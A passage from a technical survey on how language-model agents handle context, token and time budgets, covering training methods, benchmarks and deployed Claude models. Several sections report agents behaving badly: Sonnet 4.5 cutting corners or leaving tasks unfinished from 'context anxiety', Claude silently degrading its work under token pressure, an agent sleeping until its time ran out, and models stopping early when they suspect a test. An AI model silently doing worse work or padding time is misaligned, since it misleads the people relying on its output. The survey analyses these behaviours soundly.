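- It can replace all the blocks with one summary.

The harness adds the search result only after that. The prompt also advises the agent to compress only when necessary, and the harness allows up to ten compressions per task.

In one recorded run, the agent had to answer 16 trivia questions. It kept everything when 45.7% of its context window was left, merged its three oldest blocks at 30.6%, and merged the whole history at 28.7%. The last two percentages are close, so the remaining space alone probably doesn't explain the different choices.

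The training method is GRPO, with five attempts at each task. Each task combines two unrelated questions, and the outcome score $R$ measures how far the words of the answers overlap with the correct ones. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } |C_t| \le B \text{ at every turn,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

which is the zero-for-overspending rule that Lamb and colleagues call Gate, applied to context. The limit starts at 8,192 tokens and falls by 1,024 every 60 training steps, so the last 60 of the 300 steps use 4,096.

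Wu and colleagues impose the limit by lowering the maximum length the model can process. A run that overflows probably couldn't have continued anyway. If so, the reward is close to an ordinary outcome reward with a hard cutoff, and the important additions are the visible numbers, the model's ability to act on them and the shrinking limit.

### Results with and without reinforcement learning

The researchers tested two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, in a context window of about 8,000 tokens. One test, BrowseComp-Plus, is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, scored by the share of questions answered correctly. The other combines 32 questions into one task and adds up their scores, so the maximum is 32.

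| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 7B | 32 questions, 7B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | 32 questions, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.208 |
| Search-R1 | 0.099 | 1.022 | 0.128 | 0.998 |
| Summary when the window fills | 0.078 | 0.567 | 0.137 | 2.848 |
| MEM1 | 0.035 | 1.210 | 0.131 | 0.909 |
| ContextBudget, no reinforcement learning | 0.031 | 0.305 | 0.080 | 0.208 |
| ContextBudget, trained | 0.127 | 2.938 | 0.147 | 4.545 |

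Without reinforcement learning, both models scored lower on BrowseComp-Plus with the method than with a plain agent that never compresses its context (0.031 against 0.089 for the smaller one). An untrained model can be given the exact amount of space it has left and still discard the wrong things. Training raised the smaller model's score to 0.127, the best in its group. The larger model scored only one point higher than an agent that writes a summary when the window fills, and Wu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs.

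The gains on the 32-question tasks are much larger, but the paper overstates one of them. It reports a fivefold improvement over MEM1 with the 30-billion-parameter model (4.545 against 0.909), but that version of MEM1 appears to have used MEM1's prompt without its reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gives a fairer comparison because both methods were trained on two-question tasks, and the ratio there is 2.4. The paper also gives two different scores for Search-R1 on 32 questions, 1.022 in the main results and 0.461 in the appendix, for what looks like the same setting. ContextBudget leads by a wide margin with either score.

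Reinforcement learning also makes a model better at searching, so some of the improvement is unrelated to context. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Search-R1, which can't compress, improved only marginally when they showed it the budget numbers. When they removed the numbers from the full method, its scores dropped across window sizes and task lengths. They don't say whether they retrained the model without the numbers or just deleted them from the prompt. If they just deleted them, part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar prompt. Telling the agent the size of the next result before loading it raised the 32-question score slightly, from 2.818 to 2.938.

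### How compression changed as space ran short

The training schedule strongly affected whether the agent learned to compress its context. When the limit stayed at 8,192 tokens, compression fell to nearly zero after step 100. This makes sense because the limit gave the agent no reason to compress: its context peaks at only about 2,000 tokens on two-question tasks after training. When the limit shrank during training, the agent compressed increasingly often. The fixed-limit variant did best on two-question tasks (0.967) but scored only 1.319 on 32-question tasks.

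A third variant picked a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 at random for each training step. It performed worst, and its reward collapsed after step 180. This complicates the view that agents learn to ration from varied budgets, because Lamb and colleagues mixed six budgets throughout training without such trouble. Perhaps the tight limit was too hard for a model that hadn't yet learned to write summaries. Random limits after a gradual start would be worth trying, which Wu and colleagues don't report doing.

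At test time, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent compressed its context more often as the number of questions grew. With the window fixed at 8k tokens, it averaged 1.12 compressions for two questions, 1.38 for eight, 2.32 for 16 and 2.68 for 32. MEM1's average fell from 1.92 to 1.28 over the same range because it increasingly answered too early.

The researchers also varied the window itself, including a size twice as large as any in training.

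| 32 questions, 7B model | 4k window | 8k window | 16k window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBudget, score | 2.06 | 2.94 | 3.25 |
| ContextBudget, peak tokens | 4,001 | 6,437 | 8,795 |
| Search-R1, score | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Search-R1, peak tokens | 3,318 | 5,066 | 6,810 |
| MEM1, score | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| MEM1, peak tokens | 1,362 | 1,362 | 1,362 |

Peak context length alone is weak evidence of rationing, since Search-R1 also fills more of a larger window without managing it. But the ContextBudget agent used the extra room when it was available and still scored respectably when it had little, which is roughly what rationing should look like. Wu and colleagues describe its performance as nearly unchanged by smaller windows. That is true for up to 16 questions, but with 32 questions the score fell by more than a third when the window shrank from 16k to 4k tokens.

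The real limit changed along with the stated one, so this test still doesn't cleanly separate their effects. Telling the agent it has 4k tokens when it actually has 16k would show how much of the behaviour comes from the stated limit.

### Deleting everything at every turn

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to condense its context at every turn. The model rewrites a set of notes that combines its reasoning with what it has learned, and the harness then deletes the older notes, queries and search results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on two-question tasks kept its memory use nearly constant on tasks with up to 16 questions, although the reward covered only task success.

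Most of the context saving came from the harness, not from training with an outcome reward. Zhou and colleagues ran an untrained model of the same size with the same prompt and the same deletions. On 16 questions, its context peaked at about 1,330 tokens, against 1,040 for the trained model and 3,840 for a 14-billion-parameter model that kept its whole history. Training changed what the notes contained, and the average number of correct answers rose from 0.40 to 1.97 out of 16, compared with 0.57 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

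An agent with its full history can count its own turns, but the deletions prevent a MEM1 agent from doing so. Zhou and colleagues feared that it would have trouble deciding when to stop, so they put the number of turns left in front of every search result. The agent gets no such signal for context, but it has no way to ration context anyway, which is why its results in the table above are the same in all three windows.

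### Learning to write the summary

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also has the harness decide when to compress the context, but compresses it much less often. The paper trains two coding models, GLM-4.7-Flash with a window of 64,000 tokens and GLM-4.5-Air with 80,000. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the harness adds a fixed instruction asking the model for a summary. The new context contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns in full. The harness can do this up to three times in a run.

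The final task reward trains the summaries along with everything else. To check that summaries matter, the researchers first kept the same model as the coding agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

Spreading credit across a compressed run takes some care. Each compression splits the run into segments, and the training code processes them separately. If it puts the final reward at the end of every segment, a summary written early in the run looks as though it came just before success. Li, Hou and colleagues use a critic and scale down the advantage of each token by the amount of work that came later:

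$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{local}}_{s,i},$$

where $A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$ is the advantage of token $i$ computed inside segment $s$, $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is a decay factor just below 1. With $\lambda = 1 - 1/45{,}000$, which their formula gives for a response of 30,000 tokens, a summary followed by another 15,000 tokens keeps 72% of its credit. Without this correction, GLM-4.5-Air fixed 63.0% of bugs instead of 66.4%.

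The researchers compared four versions of each model on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. All versions could compress their context during the test.

| Training | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compression | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
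| With compression, summaries untrained | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| CompactionRL | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training the summaries added 1.5 to 2 points on SWE-bench and more on Terminal-Bench. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, use the method to train it.

The model's summaries became longer and more detailed over training, but they became shorter when they were left out of the update. A longer summary leaves the agent less room for later work, so choosing its length is a small allocation decision, which the outcome reward seems to have taught the model to make. But the model gets no information about how much space is left, and the harness compresses at the same point whatever the model is doing, so I would call this learning to summarize well under a fixed rule.

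The final reward also gives imprecise feedback on how well an agent summarizes its context. *RECAP* (2026) explains that this reward scores the run as a whole, while the effect of one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. The paper proposes an additional training signal that evaluates each compression directly.

### Letting the model choose the moment

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a command to compress its history at any time. The untrained model, Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, rarely used the command, even when the prompt gave explicit rules for it. This is unsurprising, since compressing interrupts work that is going fine.

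The researchers therefore started with demonstrations. A stronger model (GPT-5.5-Codex) reviewed each step the agent took on training tasks. It could replace a badly timed decision, repair a summary that left out the target file, or redirect the agent when it repeated a search. The run then continued from the corrected step. After imitating 1,052 such runs, the agent compressed its context on 44.3% of test tasks.

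Reinforcement learning came next, with an all-or-nothing reward based on the outcome and no term for compression or cost. Use of the command rose to 58.5% of tasks, and the share of summaries that left out important information fell from 3.1% to 0.2%. The agent solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 32.2% after imitation alone and 30.4% for the original model.

An outcome reward can thus strengthen a habit of compressing context, at least once demonstrations have established it. But this agent wasn't responding to scarcity, since no run in this test came close to filling its 256,000-token window. It learned to compress at natural breaks, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before starting the fix. It may have learned this partly because training runs stopped at 32,000 tokens, and then kept the habit in the larger window.

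The habit saved money all the same. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran the same trained model while ignoring its compression commands. With a spending cap of $0.10 per task, the version that really compressed solved 19.9 percentage points more tasks, and at $4.00 the difference was 1.9 points. Shorter histories make every later turn cheaper, so an agent that gives up detail gets more turns for its money. (Part of the difference may arise because a model trained to work from summaries does worse without them.)

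Agents can sometimes time context compression well without being trained to do it. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interrupt a model at regular intervals and ask it whether to compress. They give it a written checklist, under which it should compress when it has settled a sub-question and wait when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 46.4% on three search benchmarks with this method and 41.5% when the harness compressed at 30% of the window. When the model decided without the checklist, it scored 41.0%, no better than the fixed rule.

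The same paper shows how much badly timed summaries can reduce accuracy. A small model solving mathematics problems summarized its work every 16,000 tokens. Its answer changed after a summary 2,495 times, and 1,009 of those changes were from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was correct would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%, although no real agent can know when its answer is correct.

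Wang and colleagues use a small separate classifier, rather than the acting model, to judge which parts of the history are safe to replace. Across 260 tasks, it cut total tokens by 52% with practically no change in average reward. The agent itself does not learn to save context.

| Method | Who decides when to compress | Is the remaining space in the prompt? | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
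| MEM1 | Harness, every turn | No | Task success |
| CompactionRL | Harness, at a threshold | No | Task success |
| Self-compacting agents | Model, at regular checks | No | No training |
| AutoCompact | Model, at any time | No | Task success, after demonstrations |
| ContextBudget | Model, before each search result | Yes | Task success within the limit |

Of these, only ContextBudget trains an agent to act on how much of the context window is left, though this isn't necessarily the best way to manage context. If a long history makes a model perform worse, the agent should clear it at a natural break even if plenty of room remains, and the AutoCompact results suggest that this is often right. Reacting to the remaining space becomes important when the window is small for the task, as it was by design in the ContextBudget experiments.

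### The same compaction budget, different Claude models

Evidence from deployed models is more limited. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes giving several Claude models different compaction budgets on BrowseComp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of budget, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic presents this as a sign that its models have become better at choosing what to remember.

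The post doesn't define the compaction budget. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes similar search tests in which the harness compressed the context every 50,000 tokens and the run could continue to a total of 3 or 10 million tokens. If the BrowseComp tests worked the same way, a larger budget meant a longer run, and the harness still controlled when compression happened.

Sonnet 4.5's accuracy may have stayed at 43% for at least two reasons. The model may have stopped early and left the additional tokens unused, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with its searches, or it may have kept going and lost information it needed each time it wrote a summary. Anthropic publishes no token counts for these runs that would show which happened. Both are plausible, since the company also found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit, which is known as context anxiety.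 Another kind of memory did help the model on BrowseComp-Plus, where a folder in which it could save notes and read them later raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

The models also differ in much more than memory. Opus is a larger and more capable line than Sonnet, and better searching would raise the scores too. For example, Opus 4.6 went from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp when it could write code to filter its tool results before reading them. This filtering also saves context, but by keeping material from entering the window.

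Later results were uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% with a limit of 10 million tokens, down from 83.7% for Opus 4.6, according to All Things How. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as single agents. These are single scores at a large budget, so they don't show whether the newer models would adjust to a small one. Anthropic hasn't said whether it rewarded any of these models for staying within a budget, so it's unclear which kind of training produced the jump from 43% to 84%.

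## Models that track their remaining context and finish too early

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an exact count of the space left in its context window, and developers soon found that it rushed to finish when it estimated that little space was left. This is the best-documented reaction to a remaining budget in any deployed model. The developers' workaround also gives fairly clear evidence of what the model was reacting to.

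### A running count of the window

Anthropic introduced this feature, which it calls context awareness, with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025. Its servers automatically add the token counts to the model's input. At the start of a conversation, the model gets its total, which was 200,000 tokens for most customers, 500,000 in the enterprise version of the Claude app, and a million for developers testing a larger window. After each tool call, it gets an update, for example that it has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left.

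Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares a model that can't see how much context it has left to a contestant in a cooking show with no clock. Anthropic also wrote that it had trained Claude to use the count of remaining context to persist in a task until the very end, so the stated aim was to use the whole window rather than save any of it. Anthropic didn't explain what the training rewarded, whether the totals varied between episodes, or how it scored runs that overflowed.

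At about the same time, Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* warned that in harnesses that compact the context or let the agent save it to files, Claude might sometimes wrap up its work as it neared the context limit. It advised developers to tell the model that compaction is automatic, so it can work indefinitely and shouldn't stop early to save tokens.

This advice is necessary because the count measures the space left in the context window, not how much of the run is left. If the harness doesn't compact the context, the run ends when the count reaches zero, so the agent needs to finish before then. If the harness does compact, it summarizes the context when the window fills, and the agent continues with the freed space. The model can't tell from the count alone which case it is in.

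In October 2026, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as having the feature, the last two with totals of a million tokens. By late November, it listed only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and stated that no other model receives the count. It gave no reason for the change, so it may have corrected a mistake or stopped sending the count to the other two. It also removed the sentence about training. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms, which leaves Haiku 4.5 as the only model there with a built-in count.

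### What Cognition saw

Cognition makes Devin, a programming agent. According to Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, switching Devin to Sonnet 4.5 raised its planning performance by 18% and its scores on complete tasks by 12%. But the model behaved so differently from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. Two of the reasons, according to Kellogg (2025) in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, were that the model summarized aggressively near the end of its context window and wrote its thoughts and observations into files.

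*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) describes Cognition's findings in more detail. As Sonnet 4.5 neared its context limit, it began summarizing its work unprompted and making quicker decisions in order to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that little context remained, even when it had plenty left. Cognition's researchers wrote that it "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left", and that its wrong estimates were very precise.

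Some of this behaviour is useful. An agent that is about to lose its history should write notes, and Cognition noticed more note-taking near the end of the window, where it helps most. The problem was that the agent wrapped up too early. An agent that finishes with 100,000 tokens left instead of 10,000 leaves half its window unused.

The wrong estimates are puzzling because Anthropic's servers give the model the exact figure after every tool call. The model could be relying on an old figure, but that would usually be too high, since the remaining space shrinks as the agent works. An old figure would be too low just after the harness shortens the history. If the summary written at that point includes a figure of 15,000 tokens remaining, that figure is far too low until the next update. This explanation is a guess, and neither company has published a test that would confirm it.

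### A window that the agent couldn't fill

To address this, Cognition turned on the million-token window but capped the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. According to Nolan, this restored the model's normal behaviour and eliminated the shortcuts. The table shows the count the model would receive at three points in a run, assuming that the count works as Anthropic describes.

| Tokens used | Remaining, as shown with the standard window | Remaining, as shown with the million-token window | Actual space before Cognition's cap |
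|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 | 50,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 |

At 190,000 tokens, the agent has the same amount of text in its window under both settings, and the same amount of space before the harness steps in. The settings differ only in how much space the agent is told it has left. The model hurried under only one of them, so it was probably reacting to its estimate of the remaining space rather than to how full its window was.

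This is an informal version of the test described at the start, which changes the stated limit but not the real one. An agent that rations well should do better when it knows the real limit. Sonnet 4.5 apparently worked better when the stated limit was too high, so it was reacting to its budget without rationing it well. The two tests aren't quite the same, though, because a run in Cognition's harness can continue after the window fills, which makes knowing the real limit less useful.

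Nolan also reports no rates, so it isn't clear how often the model took shortcuts before the change or whether it still took any afterward. The larger window changed both the number of tokens left and the share of the total left, and the model might react to either. Cognition could have separated the two by comparing a model with 50,000 of 200,000 tokens left to one with 50,000 of a million left. The million-token mode was also a trial feature, and Anthropic might have run the model differently in it.

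With this remedy, the agent can no longer prepare for the real limit because it doesn't know where the limit is, so the harness has to decide when to compress the history and what to save. The cap did keep every request below 200,000 tokens, the length above which Anthropic charged twice the usual input price and one and a half times the output price.

### Resets instead of summaries

Anthropic saw the same habit, the context anxiety mentioned earlier, in its own long coding runs. It defines context anxiety by the limit a model believes it is approaching, which may not be the real one. Compaction wasn't enough to get good performance from Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, so Anthropic's engineers used context resets, in which the harness ends the session and starts a fresh agent with an empty window. The new agent reads a structured handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps.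 A reset complicates the harness, adds tokens and delay, and fails if the handoff leaves out something the next agent needs.

Anthropic's explanation for why compaction failed is that it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A model that reacts only to its remaining token count should stop hurrying to finish after compaction, because compressing 180,000 tokens of history into 10,000 should bring the count back up to 190,000. But the summary may carry over a plan to finish soon. Harnesses also usually compact late, so the agent approaches the limit again in every window and can wrap up before the summary comes. In Anthropic's earlier harness, each session covered one feature from a list, and a session that ended a little early did limited harm because another agent picked up the list.

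When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared, and the engineers removed the resets and ran the whole build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In a later post, Anthropic went further, writing that the behaviour was gone and the resets no longer served a purpose, and it repeated this in its advice on harness design. None of the three posts gives a measurement.

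The change may be an improvement in the model, as Anthropic presents it, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Opus 4.5 doesn't receive the running count of its remaining context. If that was already true when the engineers tested it, they changed the model and removed the count at the same time, so Opus 4.5 had no number to react to unless the harness supplied one.

Training might also have changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* describes that model as the company's first natively trained to work across several context windows through compaction. A model trained this way learns that a full window doesn't end the run, so it should have much less reason to finish early. Anthropic hasn't said whether it trained Opus 4.5 this way.

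### Limits that don't apply

A milder form of this behavior reappeared in 2026. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in very long sessions where the model suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid showing the count where possible. If the harness must show it, they can tell the model that it has ample context and shouldn't stop or summarize because of context limits.

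This helps to explain the earlier case. Fable 5 has no built-in count of its remaining context, so a countdown can bring on the behaviour even in a model that doesn't normally see one. However, the reassurance is reliable only if the developer knows what the harness does when the window is full. If the harness ends the run at that point, the reassurance would be false, and an agent that followed it would lose its unfinished work.

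Other cases of early stopping don't clearly involve context. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model sometimes ends its turn by describing the next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. The suggested prompt includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." But much of the prompt's effect comes from its opening sentence, which tells the model that it is working autonomously. This suggests that the early stopping is a habit of checking in with the user more than a reaction to limited context. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the ways Haiku 5.5 differs from Haiku 4.5.

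A model might also stop because it suspects it is being tested. According to *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a model is more likely to stop early if it thinks it faces only a shallow evaluation. The article cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation in about 10% of representative production conversations, and GPT-5.1 in about 4%. Sonnet 4.5 voiced similar suspicions in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Nolan. Such suspicion may account for some unfinished work, but it can't easily explain why a larger context window fixed the problem for Cognition.

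When a limit is real, hiding it may also do harm. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a blog post by wonderingaboutai, reports an experiment in which Claude silently degraded its work 20% to 44% of the time under token pressure. The post recommends stating the limit in the prompt, in addition to or instead of setting a hard limit in the request. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's experiment, which Claude helped to design and score. The advice is still compatible with Anthropic's, because an agent that will be cut off at 20,000 tokens needs to know that, while an agent whose harness compacts its context gains little from a countdown to compaction, which won't stop it.

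### Which cause fits the evidence

One likely cause is training with context cutoffs. Suppose an agent has a patch with an 80% chance of being correct. Further checks would raise that to 90% but have a 15% chance of overflowing the context window. If an overflow scores zero, continuing has an expected score of $0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.765$, which is below the 0.80 from submitting now. If the harness instead summarizes the context when the window fills, and the summary loses nothing important, continuing has an expected score of 0.90. A model that learned when to stop under the first rule would stop too early under the second.

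Kellogg guesses that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 inside Claude Code, its own coding agent. Claude Code compacts context into summaries, so if the guess is right, a full window may not have ended the training runs. The model might instead have learned to avoid compaction because summaries lose detail and make success less likely. Checking either explanation would require knowing how Anthropic scored the runs.

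Miscounting could make either habit worse. A model that has learned to finish with 20,000 tokens left will stop 60,000 tokens too soon if it thinks it has 20,000 left when it has 80,000. But miscounting can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong estimate matters only if the model already hurries when it thinks context is short.

A third possible explanation is that models lose coherence as their context grows, and so stop before the work is finished. Anthropic treats this as a separate problem from context anxiety. A reset addresses both problems, so the success of resets doesn't show which one makes models finish early. Cognition's workaround separates the two, because it changed the model's estimate of its remaining space without changing the length of the history. This counts against poor performance in long contexts as the main cause of finishing early, though it doesn't show that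 long contexts were harmless.

The public evidence therefore separates the effect of how little context a model believes it has left from the effect of how much it has actually used. It doesn't show whether cutoffs or miscounting cause the early finishes, because both work through what the model believes. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could pause a run at 120,000 tokens and continue it several times, telling the model it has 80,000, 380,000 or 880,000 tokens left, or giving it no count. Before each continuation, they could ask the model in a copy of the conversation how much space it has. If it repeats the number correctly and still hurries at 80,000, miscounting isn't the problem. If it hurries even with no count, the length of the history or a general habit is probably responsible. The harness should compact the context in every version, so that stopping early never helps.

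### Task budgets

Anthropic's newer models can instead receive a task budget, a token allowance the developer sets for a piece of work. The model sees a countdown and is supposed to use it to set priorities and finish gracefully. The table compares this countdown with the window count.

| | Context awareness | Task budget |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total? | Anthropic, from the size of the window | The developer |
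| What uses it up? | Everything in the window | New tokens that the model writes or reads |
| Does compaction restore it? | Yes, because the history gets shorter | No |
| What happens at zero? | Generation stops | The model should finish, but may continue |

In the earlier code-audit example, the agent uses 19,000 tokens of its budget over three requests, while the developer's program sends about 20,820 tokens of input. The two figures are close only because the run is short. If an agent adds 6,000 new tokens in each of 20 requests, it uses 120,000 tokens of its budget, but the program resends about 1.14 million tokens of earlier history. A budget that counted resent text would run out after a few turns.

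The budget covers everything the agent does in response to one user message. The next message starts a new budget, but the countdown currently includes any earlier history still in the window. If the user broadens the request midway, the developer can raise the total.

Anthropic expects the model to exceed this advisory budget occasionally, when stopping mid-action would do more harm than finishing. A separate, enforced limit caps the tokens the model can generate in a single request and cuts off the response when the model reaches it. A developer who needs a firm ceiling on the cost of a whole run must therefore track spending and stop the loop in the harness.

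Anthropic also warns against guessing the total. It advises developers to run typical tasks without a budget, record how many tokens each uses, and set the first budget at the 99th percentile. Only about one in a hundred of those tasks would have used more than that, so the countdown should rarely make the agent do less. Developers can then test larger and smaller totals, down to the minimum of 20,000 tokens.

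The feature is in beta for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and every model of the Claude 5 generation except Sonnet 5. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 don't support it, and neither do Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's own agent products.

Fable 5 supports task budgets, even though Anthropic advises developers not to show it a countdown of its remaining context. The feature and the advice are consistent if the model treats the two numbers differently, because developers want it to wrap up when a task budget runs low. It isn't clear that it does. Reasoning also shrinks as a task budget runs down, so a budget that is too small could produce the same hurried work that Cognition saw. Anthropic's documentation gives no figures on how closely models keep to their budgets or how much quality they lose near the end, so developers have to measure both on their own tasks.

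## Time, money and computing allowances

A harness can count steps and tokens exactly, but elapsed time is harder to track because a language model has no clock. A tool's output looks the same to the model whether the command took a second or an hour, unless the output includes a time.

A model's token count is a poor guide to elapsed time because generation speed varies. An agent's 6,000 tokens of reasoning take one minute on a server that generates 100 tokens per second and five minutes on a busy one that generates 20. To check a clock, the model has to stop thinking and call a tool. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to work on a hard exam question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, to "pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered at 15 minutes.

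Tools make time and tokens diverge further. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the time for a run of $N$ rounds as

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)}$ is the time the model takes to write in round $i$ and $t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)}$ is the time its tool takes to respond. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and writes for five seconds per round. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, it gets ten rounds, and thinking for ten more seconds each time costs it one of them. If each call takes one second, it gets 100 rounds, and the same extra thinking costs it 63. So a good agent should think hard before slow calls and experiment freely with fast ones.

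Ma and colleagues saw this trade-off when they had open models of different sizes play text adventure games with artificial delays. With no delay and a limit of one to two minutes, an eight-billion-parameter model beat versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters at one of the games, because it fit in more moves. With delays of about 50 seconds per move, the largest model did best in every game.

### Timestamps on every message

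The simplest remedy is to add timestamps to the text, but this helps less than one might expect. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations built from 76 scenarios in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks about it again. The agent should look up a stock price again after a few minutes, but it can reuse a week-old answer about a published specification. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question, and at least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again.

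The researchers tested 18 models on the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on cases that needed a new tool call and its accuracy on cases that didn't, so guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored more than 65%. The timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, although they should have called less often when no new call was needed.

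The models could apparently read the timestamps but rarely used them. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from the Qwen3 models contained one. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they treat the number of turns as a rough measure of how much time has passed. *ChronoState* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by giving the model the elapsed time through a hidden channel instead of in the prompt.

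A reminder to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing. Detailed rules with examples helped two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned several open models of up to eight billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the models' scores rose sharply on scenarios they hadn't seen. This shows that a model can learn to act on the time in its input, but it isn't evidence of rationing, because the agents had no time budget.

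### Working for exactly as long as asked

Newer agents control their time better, although they differ widely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three of them 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and added an instruction to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did each task three times, usually with the requested time quadrupling (for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes). A timer outside the agent's environment recorded how long it took. The only cutoff was hidden and set at twice the longest request for the task, so the real limit was the same for all three requests.

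| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Increase in runtime when the request is 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9 times too long or too short | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It ran past the shortest requested times in 79% of cases and stopped before the longest in 89%. The requested time affected it more on open-ended work, such as optimization contests and PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark built on research papers. The researchers estimate that requesting 16 times as much time made Fable work about 8.5 times longer on these tasks and only 1.6 times longer on the rest. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's harness, so it comes mainly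 from the models.

An agent can finish on time without making good use of the time. In 11 of 49 on-time Astra runs on agentic tasks, the agent was still improving its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. This is partly due to the instruction, which tells the agent to fill a set period even though some tasks don't need that long. Sleeping through the remaining time is an extreme case of treating a budget as a quota, as the small search agents did with their extra actions.

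For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and for about a quarter it was higher at the longest. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. But a request to work for an hour isn't a deadline, so the experiment doesn't show what Astra would leave out if it faced one.

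The agents were also poor at predicting how long they would take. Before starting, each of the three gave a median estimate of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes with no requested duration were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 and were usually too high. The models in *BAGEN* usually underestimated the budget they still needed, but the two results aren't directly comparable because these agents estimated minutes before a run, while the models in *BAGEN* mostly estimated tokens during one.

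After a run, the agents could estimate its length fairly accurately when the record included timestamps and tool durations. Sol's typical error was 7%. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two by about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions, and on the longer tasks all three were wrong by a factor of two or less. Agents therefore seem to work out the time from logs, which makes them more accurate in a command line full of timestamps than in a long stretch of silent reasoning.

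### Training on time limits

Ma and colleagues tested directly whether training helps. They started with Qwen3-8B and had it imitate a million solutions that a larger model had written under various time limits, with a timer tool it could call. They added game recordings and data-science examples. Then they used a variant of GRPO with the reward

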